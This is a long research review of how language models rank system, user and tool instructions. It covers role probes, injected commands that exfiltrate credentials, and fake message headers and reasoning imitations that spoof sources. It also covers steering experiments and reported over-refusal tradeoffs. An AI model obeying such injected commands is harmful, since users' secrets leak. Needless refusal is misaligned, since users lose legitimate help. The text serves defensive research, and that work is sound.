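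In the study, the most accurate probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the plain difference between the averages, although both predicted the outcome. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not steer with that difference, so their results don't show whether it would have done better. Their steering evidence also comes from one small model and four conflicts of style and format. Other conflicts, such as those over safety rules, could work differently.

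### When social cues settle the conflict

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2024 on 1,200 conflicts between system prompt and user over matters such as language, length and letter case. The models met single constraints 74.8% to 90.8% of the time, but in conflicts they obeyed the system prompt only 9.6% to 45.8% of the time on average. If the system label has so little authority in some models, other signals of authority might have more.

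For three of the models, Geng and colleagues then put both constraints in one user message and attributed them to sources of different status. The pairs were a chief executive and an intern, the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, and 90% of surveyed experts and a minority. Among answers that met exactly one of the two constraints, the table shows the percentage that met the one from the higher-status source.

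| Model | System over user | Executive over intern | Journal over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social hierarchies influence the models more than the system and user roles do. They suggest that models learn these hierarchies from ordinary text during initial training and learn role tags only later.

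The social scores are all higher than the system scores, but this doesn't show that each cue had an effect. The experiment swapped both the order of the constraints and their attribution, so a model that ignored the attribution should score about 50%. By that standard, GPT-4o-mini responded to all three cues, but the majority cue is the only one with clear support in all three models. Qwen2.5-7B hardly distinguished the executive from the intern, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores of 32.4% and 36.8% would mean that it followed the intern and the blog more often than not. The system scores could be low because of a preference for the later message as well as because of the label, so they need the kind of control that Balp-Straffon and colleagues added.

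An earlier version of *Control Illusion* (2025) includes a test of plain wording that seems to me more revealing than the social cues.

The researchers labelled the two instructions "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and told the model which should prevail. Obedience to the higher-priority constraint rose from 14.2% to 75.8% in Llama-3.1-70B and from 20.3% to 76.8% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This guidance worked about as well in the user message as in the system prompt. So these models could rank two instructions when the text told them how, but the role tags alone did not have that effect.

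*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) looked for the same contrast inside Llama-3.1-8B, using 120,000 prompts built on Geng and colleagues' design. From about layer 10 onwards, probes could predict which constraint the model would follow. The probe directions for the three social cues resembled one another, while the direction for system–user conflicts was nearly perpendicular to them. The model therefore seems to represent the outcome of a system–user conflict differently from that of a conflict between, for example, an executive and an intern.

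Zeng also measured how much the words of each instruction directly raised or lowered the model's score for its first output token. He counted a conflict as detected when one instruction raised the score and the other lowered it, which happened in 25.61% of system–user conflicts and 16.42% of majority–minority conflicts. The system prompt won 10.92% of the detected system–user conflicts, and the majority won 71.74% of the detected majority–minority conflicts.

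Two instructions can push a token's score in opposite directions without the model representing them as conflicting, so these figures don't establish that the model detects conflicts more often and resolves them worse, as they appear to. The measure also covers only one token, the one the model was about to write. The model will usually follow the instruction that supports that token, so the second pair of figures largely measures the same behaviour again.

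Zeng then tried to transfer the majority's influence to the system prompt. He subtracted the average activations on system–user conflicts from those on majority–minority conflicts and added the difference to new system–user prompts. Answers became shorter when the system prompt demanded a short answer and the user a long one, but also when the demands were swapped, where a shorter answer meant obeying the user. Zeng interprets this as a general boost to instruction-following, regardless of role. However, a vector that only shortened answers would have produced the same result, and a random vector of the same size also had some effect.

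### What training teaches about the label

Wallace and colleagues addressed weak labels by training models on conflicts in which the higher-ranked instruction wins. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out that the hostile text is always in the user's message, in both training and testing. A model can therefore score well either by reading the role tags or by ignoring them and recognising what hostile text looks like.

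To tell these apart, they varied where a sentence cancelling a restriction appeared. Each system prompt told the model to refuse certain requests, and the user made one. The cancelling sentence was either in the user's message, which had no authority to lift the restriction, or at the end of the system prompt, which did. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system prompt. After fine-tuning on data modelled on Wallace and colleagues' method, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%, so the sentence's location made almost no difference.

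The right behaviour in the second case is debatable because the system prompt contradicts itself. But if the model had learned to read the label, it would be hard to explain why the gap shrinks from 26 points in the first case to less than one in the second.

Wang and colleagues next trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples, so that it could not memorise attacks. In each one, the user's text could be read as data or an instruction. For example, the system prompt asks whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The model should answer "Hypothetical". The training raised resistance to two sets of attacks from 10% and 0% to 90% and 86%, and to two others from 4% to 33%.

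Two shortcuts accounted for part of this success. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user message, the model's answers stayed largely the same, because it was following whichever text looked like the kind of task it had seen in system prompts. Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced this problem and raised resistance on the four attack sets to between 72% and 96%.

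The second shortcut was closeness to the start of the text. Putting a few harmless general sentences before the main instruction, still inside the system prompt, cut accuracy on one test from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences did much less damage when placed after the instruction. To check that the meaning of the added sentences wasn't the cause, Wang and colleagues inserted empty tokens instead, and in another test they changed only the position numbers that mark each token's place. The model again stopped giving the system instruction priority as it moved farther from the start.

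Their remedy was to leave a gap of 256 or 512 in the position numbers between the system prompt and the user message. On the original training data, this raised Llama's resistance to one set of extraction attacks from 33% to 62%, though resistance to another fell from 90% to 85%. The gap is still a positional cue, but it reinforces the official label by marking the true boundary between roles, and an attacker who controls only the text can't move it.

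Training on one kind of conflict also transfers unevenly to others. In the 2025 version of *Control Illusion*, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on four types of formatting conflict and tested on two new types. The gains were inconsistent, even though the tasks were the same. Chen and colleagues found that models trained on conflicts between constraints improved further when the training data also included conflicts between whole tasks. A model that had learned to use the label should not need separate training for each kind of conflict, so both results suggest that models partly learn to handle the specific kinds they were trained on.

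### OpenAI's attempt to train without shortcuts

OpenAI designed a larger dataset with these shortcuts in mind. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, which strengthens answers that earn a reward. The tasks are deliberately easy, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN, so that failures come from the conflict between instructions rather than from difficulty. A program grades every answer. During training, a second model writes a conflicting lower-priority message, tests it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revises it until it works or the attempts run out.

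Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and the score on OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections rose from 0.44 to 1.00. The success rate of 127 paid testers who adapted their attacks to the model fell from 36.2% to 11.7%. The rate at which the model's chat answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, fell modestly, from 0.71 to 0.66.

Part of the dataset is designed to keep the model from learning to refuse as a shortcut. It contains requests that look forbidden but are allowed, such as a request for a password that the system prompt describes as not confidential. Without these examples, the trained model's robustness score was slightly higher (0.957 against 0.941), but its score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and its helpfulness on safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613. Judged on robustness alone, a model that had partly learned to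 refuse any request mentioning a password therefore looked better.

These examples require the model to work out what the higher-ranked instruction permits, which takes more than recognising suspicious words, but it can do this without reading the role tag. The researchers put hostile instructions only in lower-priority roles so that their grading programs would stay valid. Wang and colleagues identified this same pattern as the source of the ambiguity.

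The results by type of conflict are a better fit for a model that learned to distrust users and tools than for one that learned to compare labels. Scores rose from 0.84 to 0.95 when the system prompt conflicted with the user, and from 0.83 to 0.95 when the developer conflicted with the user. (OpenAI now separates its own system message from the message of the developer who builds the application.) When the system message conflicted with the developer's, the score stayed at 0.86. A model that had learned the whole ranking should have improved there too, unless something else limited the score. Moving the same sentence between roles, as Wang and colleagues did, would test this more directly.

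### Training models to reason about the conflict

Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, trained models to work out how the instructions relate before answering. They used 7,192 examples, half of which paired a system prompt with a conflicting user message, and rewarded the models for meeting the system prompt's constraint. They also included a hint in the system prompt to think about this relation and give the system prompt precedence.

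None of the training examples involved tools, so conflicts with tool results are a useful test of whether the training transfers. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on these conflicts was 4.39% without reasoning, 26.60% with reasoning, 33.25% with reasoning and the hint, and 38.66% after training. The hint added about seven points, and training added about five more.

Transfer to longer conversations was much stronger. Accuracy on multi-turn conflicts rose from 40.63% with the hint alone to 84.53% after training, although the training examples had only one turn. On a broader set of conflicts, the share of reasoning traces that explicitly discussed the relation between system and user instructions rose from 68.06% to 91.53%. This increase makes it more plausible that the model learned to look for the higher-ranked instruction, a step that Kariyappa and Suh found missing from many traces as conversations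 grew longer.

Among these training studies, the best evidence that a model uses the label is a trace in which it explicitly discusses roles. But the higher-ranked instruction normally comes first in both system–user conflicts and tool conflicts, so a model that had learned to follow the earlier instruction could improve on both without using the label. Wang and colleagues' results show that models do learn rules of this kind.

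A stronger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, gained nearly as much from the hint as from training. Its accuracy on the broader set of conflicts rose from 71.08% to 90.96% with the hint and to 92.50% with training. The model could already apply the ranking when reminded of it, much like the models that improved when Kariyappa and Suh gave them a fixed reminder.

*Know Thy Enemy* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also trains models to reason first, but its stated goal is to identify malicious instructions rather than the "role boundary" that the label marks. The models learn to list every instruction in the context, judge whether each one violates the system prompt, and then decide which to follow. On average, four small models trained this way resisted 93.4% of indirect injections meant to divert them from their task, compared with 60.1% when trained the same way without the written reasoning.

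Comparing each instruction with the system prompt works well when the two clearly conflict, but less well when a stranger's request fits the application's purpose. Suppose the system prompt of an email assistant says to help with scheduling, and an incoming email asks for a list of the user's free afternoons. The request doesn't violate the system prompt and would be proper if the user had made it, so the assistant has to know who is asking to handle it correctly.

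## Measuring the source a model perceives

To handle a stranger's request correctly, an email assistant must keep track of who wrote it. Ye and colleagues argue that models often fail to do this because of what they call *role confusion*: a model infers the source of a text mostly from its style or its claims about itself, and the role tag has little influence. The model can then follow a command on a web page because it represents the command as coming from the user. Testing this requires a probe that has learned to recognise only the effect of tags.

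### Building a role probe

A probe trained on ordinary conversations could learn to detect style instead of tags. It would then give reasoning-style text a high reasoning score under any tag, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the tags.

Ye and colleagues built their probes from text with no conversational style:

1. They wrapped 250 neutral passages of 1,024 tokens in each of the five role tags, which gave 1,250 sequences per model.
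2. They ran the sequences through the model and recorded its activations at every token of the passages. They left out the tag tokens, so the probe had to learn what a tag does to the text inside it.
3. At each layer, they fitted a classifier that converts a token's activations h into a probability for each role r:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

Here w_r and b_r are the fitted weights and constant for role r, and the sum runs over all the roles. The probability of the user role is the token's *userness*, and the probability of the reasoning role is its *CoTness*, after "chain of thought". The probabilities add up to 1, so the probe cannot indicate that a token fits none of the roles.

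Some chat formats put a model's reasoning inside the tags for its reply. The reply then always starts later in the text, so a probe could learn to recognise replies by their position. To control for this, the researchers put random filler of varying length in the reasoning block and matching filler in front of the other roles.

They accepted a probe only if it was accurate on new neutral passages and identified the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations. The second requirement is demanding because the probe wasn't trained on conversations. But tags and style agree in such conversations, so a probe that passes could be responding to either.

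### Changing the tags and keeping the words

To separate the effect of the tags from that of the words, Ye and colleagues took a short conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b and changed only the tags. The model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when they wrapped the entire conversation in user tags. In that last version, the reasoning's userness was only 2%.

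The result without tags is the strangest, because the probe was trained only on the effects of tags. Ye and colleagues infer that the model has no separate features for "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning". Tags and style both shift the activations in the same direction, and style has the larger effect.

They repeated the test on four models with 200 conversations from two public datasets. They kept the human-written messages and had each model rewrite the replies in its own style. Then they wrapped each conversation in tool tags, which is roughly what happens when a web page contains a user-like command. The table shows the scores for the user-written text.

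| Model | Userness in user tags (%) | Userness in tool tags (%) | Tool score in tool tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

The tool tags lowered userness by 3 to 12 points. If the tags alone had determined which source the model perceived, userness would have fallen close to zero.

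One reason to be careful with these numbers is that a tool result can contain a chat log, and a model summarising the log has to represent which lines a user wrote. High userness might therefore partly mean that the text is a user's words quoted in a document. The probe has no category for quoted users, so it can't distinguish this case from one where the model's own user is addressing it, and only the latter should give a text any authority.

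The probe's scores may also exaggerate how much style matters to the later layers that decide what the model does. In the training passages, only the tag differed between roles, whereas real conversations vary enormously in style. If style shifts the activations even slightly along the probe's directions, it can affect the scores much more than the tag does.

The choice of training text seems to matter. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) trained role probes on made-up conversations of several messages instead of single messages. Because these conversations contain more than one tag, a probe has to find which tag applies to the current token. Training worked best when the messages were random tokens. These probes separated successful injections from harmless tool results almost perfectly, and clearly beat the best of more than 100 versions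 of Ye and colleagues' design. So the original probes were probably a rather noisy measure of perceived source.

Other work suggests that models represent the status of a text as well as its style. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, wrote user messages that either told the model to carry out a short command or asked it to summarise a note containing the same command. They trained a probe to tell the two cases apart on prompts in which quotation marks went with one case, then tested it on prompts in which they went with the other. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.92 on both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that used only features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.51.

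This doesn't contradict the tag experiments, because the user told the model how to treat the command and no tags changed. The two studies also probed different tokens. Yu and colleagues probed the last token before the model acts, while Ye and colleagues probed the tokens of the text in question. A command's own tokens might look like user text while the model, at the last token and having read everything, also represents the command as material to summarise.

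High probe accuracy alone would prove little in either case. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports probes that read source labels from activations with 97.5% to 100% accuracy, but nonsense labels were just as easy to separate, so the probes may have detected only the labels' wording. Ye and colleagues' probes are less open to this objection because they still worked on text without tags.

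### Telling a model who is speaking

Style is hard to vary for user text because users have no single way of writing. Ye and colleagues therefore varied the claims about the source in the surrounding text. They placed one command, which told an agent to send a file of credentials to an outside server, in 212 framings. Of these, 73 contained a plain statement of the source, 42 used message headers from other models' formats, 67 were small variations in formatting, and 30 contained no claim. They measured userness only over the command's tokens, which were the same in every framing.

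Framings worded as coming from the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by userness. A plain statement in the text moved the command's activations in the direction a genuine user tag would.

The researchers then ran 1,000 attempts on an agent using gpt-oss-20b. In each, the agent had to summarise one of ten Wikipedia pages with the framed command hidden in it. The agent carried out the command 2% of the time in the group of attempts with the lowest userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Models also obeyed text that imitated their own reasoning, but rephrasing the same argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

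User-claiming framings might simply be better attacks for some reason unrelated to perceived source. To check this, Ye and colleagues fitted a regression that includes both the userness U of the command (from 0 to 1) and the source that the framing claimed:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 U + 0.84 (if it claims the user) − 0.64 (if it claims a tool)

By this estimate, raising userness by 0.1 multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, whatever source the framing claims. This is good evidence that userness carries information beyond the claim. But at equal userness, claiming to be the user still multiplies the odds by about 2.3. This second effect should be zero if the claim worked only through perceived source and the probe measured perceived source perfectly. So either the probe is noisy or the claim also works in another way, perhaps by making the command look like a separate message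 instead of part of an article.

The regression can't show whether perceived source causes compliance or some other property correlated with it does. The security tester Owain Mogford reproduced the direction of the main results on the same model but could not establish that perceived source was the cause. *Steering Role Confusion*, however, reports a causal effect.

The association also appears in other models. Gupta and Tembey adapted the role probes to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it and measured how strongly each model represented injected text as system text. This measure separated successful injections from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma. For unsuccessful injections, the figures were 0.63 and 0.76. Role confusion predicts higher figures for successful injections, although the gap on Gemma is small.

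The role score was a mediocre detector of injections in general (0.71 and 0.77). Measuring how far the model's attention moved away from the user's task identified successful injections better on both models. Gupta and Tembey also put the external content inside the user's message, where its official role is already user, so they did not test the mismatch between tool tags and user style that matters most for agents.

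Models are often right to respond to a declared source. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) added a statement that competed with a target action and changed only the words marking the statement as trusted or untrusted. The statement cut the odds of the target action about eightfold when marked as trusted and about threefold when marked as untrusted. A model that ignored such markers would be worse at reading reports, forwarded emails and other texts that quote several people. Training therefore has to teach models that the tag limits what a text's statements about its own origin can establish, rather than simply teach them to disregard those statements.

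The untrusted competitor's threefold effect is worrying for a different reason. The models discounted the statement but were still far from ignoring it.

### Early text counts as system text

For the system role, position seems to be the cue that competes with the tag. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, at the hundredth token. The untagged text at the very beginning had a system score close to 100%. The score fell almost steadily from there, and the real system prompt scored only about 5%. When they put the system prompt at the start instead, its score also dropped quickly from token to token.

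The probe's training data controlled for position, so the probe should not have learned to associate early tokens with the system role. The model itself most likely makes this association, because its system messages normally come first, which makes being first almost as good a cue as the tag. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a fine-tuned model gave its main instruction less weight when other text came before it.

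The representation also predicts behaviour to some extent. Ye and colleagues took 160 conflicts between system prompt and user from Geng and colleagues' work and compared how system-like and how user-like the model's activations were before it answered. The ratio predicted whether the model would follow the user's instruction with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens in the prompt.

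This could explain why the later lines of a long system prompt have less effect, but not why obedience falls as a conversation grows. In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it, so adding turns after a system prompt can't make its tokens any less system-like. When Gemma-4-31B-IT stopped obeying its English-only rule after eight inserted turns, the rule's representation was the same as it had been after one. The model must have used the rule differently later in the conversation.

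Ye and colleagues ran the system-role experiment on one model and leave others to future work. The input was also very unusual, with a correctly tagged system prompt in the middle of scrambled, untagged text.

Behavioural tests show that tags affect how models behave. *Position, Role or Label?* gave 14 open models two conflicting lines, either in one message or in two. Within one message, the first line won 72% to 95% of the time. Across two messages, it won 20 to 61 percentage points less often, which would be hard to explain if the models did not register the boundary.

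But the models did not use the roles as intended. When choosing a tool or a place to write a file, they followed an operator's policy over a competing instruction less often when the policy was in the real system message than when the same labelled text was in a user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 points and appeared in every model. The models therefore seem to use tags more reliably to divide text into messages than to rank those messages.

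### Recognising a role or recognising an attack

Wang and colleagues pointed out that a model can resist an embedded command by identifying the command's role or by recognising a familiar attack. Ye and colleagues call these *role perception* and *attack memorisation*. Role perception should work however an attacker phrases the command, but memorised resistance, such as refusing a familiar kind of request to upload a file of secrets, should fail when an attacker finds a phrasing that training did not cover.

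Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections mostly by memorisation. They cite the probe results and also the fact that models from late 2025 scored almost perfectly on fixed sets of injections, yet human attackers who could revise their attempts succeeded nearly every time.

A comparison between two of their experiments supports them, though they don't make it. User-style text in tool tags had almost the same userness in gpt-oss-20b (88%) and gpt-oss-120b (85%). In a separate test with ordinary injected commands, the smaller model complied 26% of the time and the larger one at most 2%. The larger model was apparently not safer because of a much better representation of roles. The comparison also shows that high userness isn't enough to produce compliance.

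Gupta and Tembey found that a probe trained to detect injected text separated unsuccessful injections from harmless prompts more clearly than it separated successful ones (0.90 against 0.64 on Qwen, and 0.98 against 0.82 on Gemma). This fits the idea that models mainly resist the attacks they recognise, but it would also appear if crude attacks were easier for any detector to spot.

However, the two categories leave out other ways of resisting. A model might refuse to send credentials to an unknown server no matter who asked, or ignore a command because it is unrelated to summarising a page. It could do either without knowing the command's source or remembering an attack. Success by adaptive attackers doesn't prove memorisation either, since they would also beat a model that usually perceives roles correctly.

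The probe experiments were also limited in scope. Ye and colleagues probed four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and measured the link between userness and compliance only in gpt-oss-20b, the least resistant of the six models in their agent test. That model may also be unusual. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) report in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* that it separates all the roles especially well, while fewer of the other models had a clear, separate direction for reasoning. Linear probes would also miss a representation of the tag that doesn't lie along a direction.

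It is unclear whether the conclusion holds for newer models, which follow very few standard injections. Those low rates could result from either memorisation or role perception. A better test must use disguises that are likely to be new to the model and measure how often the model does the same task for its real user.

Edelman and colleagues used text that imitated both the style of a user's message and the boundary between messages in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work. The software around a model never turns typed text into genuine boundary tokens, so a model can reliably identify the source of text by finding the last genuine boundary and reading the role that follows it. Edelman and colleagues proved that even a two-layer network can implement this rule.

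GPT-5.4 carried out the tasks 49.8% of the time when the user asked and 47.8% of the time when the request appeared in a tool result. For Claude Opus 5 the rates were 28.6% and 29.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. The other four models, from Anthropic and Google, followed injected requests 63% to 96% as often as the user's requests. Claude Opus 5's low rate of following injected requests came almost entirely from reluctance to do the tasks at all, since it gave those requests about as much authority as the user's.

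The attackers had an advantage in this test because the tool results could contain any characters. With the benchmark's default formatting, the injections still worked 87% as often as real requests on GPT-5.4 but did not work on Claude Opus 5. In another common output format, they worked 84% as often as real requests on Claude Opus 5.

These results support Ye and colleagues' main conclusion, that models don't reliably use the tag to identify a source, but give less support to the claim that style dominates. Edelman and colleagues also showed models a conversation and asked whether the message containing a certain phrase was a tool result. In some conversations the style was misleading, and in others the text was neutral but contained imitation boundaries. Style hardly ever misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation boundaries did. GPT-5.4 had more trouble with style.

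Training may produce this difference. Edelman and colleagues trained a tiny model in stages that resemble the training of a real one. After learning to hold conversations, it relied on style and resisted imitation boundaries. Further training taught it to resist misleading style, but imitation boundaries then began to mislead it. When they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B against misleading style, it did well on new examples of misleading style, but its accuracy on imitation boundaries never exceeded 36%. Training against imitation boundaries did not improve accuracy on misleading style.

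If no training example contains a fake boundary, a rule that trusts every apparent boundary and a rule that trusts only real ones give the same answers on every example, so training cannot favour the right rule.

This suggests a kind of resistance that falls between memorising attacks and truly perceiving roles. A model that has learned to detect boundaries will resist commands in wordings it has never seen, but it still relies on a cue that an attacker can copy. I expect many newer models are in this position, in different ways, although six commercial models and one fine-tuned one are weak evidence for this.

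Resistance without role perception can also cause problems. According to Ye and colleagues, the newest closed models mostly resist text that imitates their reasoning, but they seem to do this by discounting reasoning in general, including their own. If so, a model's written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to what it will do next. A model that has learned to treat every request to upload a file as suspect will also sometimes refuse when its user makes one.

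Edelman and colleagues' question about who sent a message measures perceived source well, but not in every case. In their tests, models named the wrong sender for part of a tool result if and only if that part was an injection that had fooled them. But when the injection also told the model how to answer such questions, Gemma 4 31B almost never named the wrong sender and Qwen3.5-27B did so only 25% of the time, even though the injections still worked. The revised role probes still detected them. The question is in the same stream of text as the injection, so the injected text can influence the model's answer as well as its action.

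## Whether the perceived source causes compliance

In Ye and colleagues' agent test, gpt-oss-20b carried out the same hidden command far more often when the command's userness was high. The model may have complied because it treated the command as its user's, but the framing around the command could also have made it look more like user text and separately made the model more likely to follow it. In that case, userness would predict compliance without causing it.

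The two explanations call for different defences. If perceived source causes compliance, a model should stop obeying commands in a web page once it represents the page as a web page. Otherwise, a model could represent every source correctly and still obey those commands. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to change the perceived source without changing any of the input text.

### A replication that couldn't settle the question

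Mogford attempted this in June 2026 with gpt-oss-20b and a single consumer graphics card. He used Ye and colleagues' other attack, in which the injected text imitates the model's own reasoning and argues for answering a harmful question. He tested two versions of the argument for each of 16 questions, one in the style of the model's reasoning and one in ordinary language. A judge model classified each attempt as a success or failure.

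He first steered the model along the probe's reasoning direction, which changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. With CoTness at about 0.93 for both versions, the ordinary-language version succeeded 25% of the time and the imitation 75%. Taken alone, this would be strong evidence against perceived source as the cause, since the two versions had very different success rates at the same reading.

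But a null result is informative only if the method could have changed the behaviour. As a positive control, Mogford steered the model along the difference in activations between attempts that had succeeded and attempts it had refused, a direction that should affect compliance if any direction does. Steering the ordinary-language attempts towards success lowered their success rate from 25% to 19% instead of raising it. Steering the imitations towards refusal lowered theirs from 75% to 62%. With 16 questions, these are changes of one answer and two answers. Mogford had not shown that steering could affect the decision, so he withdrew his conclusion.

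Patching had a larger effect. When he replaced the activations of the imitation text at three layers with those of the ordinary-language version, the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 25%. He then tried to attribute this drop to the four-dimensional part of the activations that the role probe reads. At its natural size, that part was too small to test. When amplified, it had no more effect than a random four-dimensional part amplified equally, and random noise as large as the full patch suppressed the attack just as well. The attack probably depends on the model continuing in a fairly specific way, which almost any large disturbance would interrupt.

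Mogford thought two other findings, neither from an intervention, somewhat favored the view that perceived source correlates with compliance without causing it. About 95% of the difference in activations between the two versions lay outside the directions the role probe uses. The probe also no longer predicted which attempts would succeed when comparing attempts within a single style.

Neither clue seems strong. Rewording a paragraph changes its vocabulary, rhythm and much else, so most of the difference would lie outside the role directions even if only those directions mattered. If the 95% is a share of squared length, the 5% inside them is a lot, because four dimensions out of nearly 3,000 would hold well under 1% of a random difference. On the second clue, CoTness varies much less within one style than between two, and a probe reading that barely changes can't predict much, especially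 with only 16 questions.

### The instrumental-variable argument

Charles Ye, who co-wrote the original paper, replied under Mogford's post as charlescye. Ye agreed that the probe's directions are "downstream measurements of the internal role feature" and said the team's early success with steering had not proved robust. On this view, Mogford's first test was the wrong one, because changing a measurement doesn't change the thing it measures. Ye based the causal claim on the experiment with 212 framings of one fixed command, and compared its design to an instrumental variable, a method from economics.

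An instrumental variable changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Suppose researchers want to know whether a vaccine prevents flu, but the people who choose to have it are healthier to begin with. The researchers send reminders to a random half of the population. If a reminder can affect flu only by getting people vaccinated, any difference in flu rates between the two halves must come from the vaccine.

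In the injection experiment, the declared source Z takes the place of the reminder, the perceived source X that of the vaccination, and compliance Y that of the flu. The standard estimate of X's effect on Y is

effect = (E[Y | Z = user] − E[Y | Z = tool]) / (E[X | Z = user] − E[X | Z = tool])

where E[Y | Z = user] is the average of Y over framings that declare the user as the source. Suppose that declaring the user instead of a tool raises success from 10% to 50% and perceived userness from 0.2 to 0.7. The estimate is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The method is attractive here because it tolerates a poor probe. If the declaration really has no other route to compliance, then any difference in compliance shows that perceived source matters, however badly userness measures it.

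The whole argument depends on that condition. If half of the rise in success came by another route, the true effect in the example would be 0.4, but the formula would still give 0.8. If all of it did, the true effect would be zero.

Ye argued by elimination that perceived source causes compliance. Userness and success are correlated, so either perceived source causes success, success causes perceived source, or some third property causes both. Success can't cause perceived source, because the model writes its answer after the measurement. A third property would have to vary with genuine role tags when the content stays the same (or the probe wouldn't pick it up), respond to false declarations, and influence compliance. Ye concluded that any realistic property that does all three is either role identity or a component of it.

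The weakness of this argument is its assumption that a single hidden property would raise both userness and compliance. A declaration could raise each through a different property. The one that raises compliance would not have to vary with genuine role tags, because the probe does not need to detect it.

Something other than the perceived source might cause a model to comply. A human assistant who opens a supplier's letter saying that her manager has approved a payment may pay because she believes the claim, even though she knows the supplier wrote it. Similarly, a model might represent a command as part of a web page and still act on it because the page says the user wants it. A false message header inside an article could also work by signalling that the article has ended and something new has begun. You might count these as components of role, but they call for different remedies. The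 assistant, for example, needs to check the claim with her manager rather than get help working out who wrote the letter.

The published data don't rule out that the declared source affects compliance by routes other than the perceived source. Such a route could explain why, in Ye and colleagues' regression, claiming to be the user still raised the odds of success at equal userness. Higher userness also went with higher success among framings that all declared the user as the source and differed only in wording and formatting. This favours the view that perceived source causes compliance, but it doesn't support the instrumental-variable argument, which relies on differences in the declared source. The regression has the same limitation because it holds the declared source fixed.

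For the attack that Mogford had studied, Ye conceded that a confound is harder to rule out, since rephrasing changes many things at once.

### Steering a command towards "user" and "tool"

In August 2026, another team steered gpt-oss-20b with a direction derived from declared sources rather than from a probe or a contrast of styles. The agent had to summarise a Wikipedia article containing a hidden command to find a file of secrets and send it away. One version of the article labelled the command as coming from the user and the other as coming from a tool, both by imitating another model's message headers. The team averaged the activations over the command's tokens in each version and subtracted the tool average from the user average. The command's wording was the same in both versions, so differences in style cancelled out. They added multiples of this direction at layer 11 and used a role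 probe at layer 14 to check that the perceived source had moved.

When the article's stated source was a tool, steering the model towards "user" raised attack success from near 0% to near 80%, with success climbing steadily as the steering got stronger. When the stated source was the user, steering towards "tool" lowered success to near 0%. Each strength was tested in 50 runs. Steering with a random vector, tested in 20 runs at each strength, did not reproduce the effect. A rate of 80% in 50 runs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

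The increase is more persuasive than the decrease. Mogford's patching showed that merely disturbing the model can stop an attack, but disturbance is very unlikely to make an agent search for a file and send it to a stranger.

This is the best evidence that the effect runs through the model's representation of the command, but it doesn't isolate perceived source. The vector includes every change the declaration makes to the command's activations. If the declaration also marks the command as authorised, or as the start of a new message, the vector includes those changes too. The steering result therefore still depends on the assumption behind the instrumental-variable argument, though in a narrower form, because steering rules out one kind of alternative route, in which the model attends directly to the words of the declaration when responding, rather than relying on how the command itself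 is represented.

Zeng's experiment is a reason for caution, because a vector meant to strengthen the system prompt's authority appeared to increase instruction-following for both system and user. A natural next test would be to build the vector from neutral text in genuine user and tool tags, as Ye and colleagues did for their probes, and see whether it has the same effect on the command. The August experiment used imitation headers, one model and one kind of attack, and it didn't try to steer CoTness, so Mogford's own question remains open.

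### The role direction in other models

Russinovich (2026) tested the role direction in a second model and got a different result. The paper's defence, *CounterSteer*, subtracts a fixed direction from the activations of every token in a tool result. To find suitable directions, Russinovich compared one that separates user text from tool text with a "behavioural" direction, the average difference in activations between cases where a model followed an embedded instruction and cases where it resisted.

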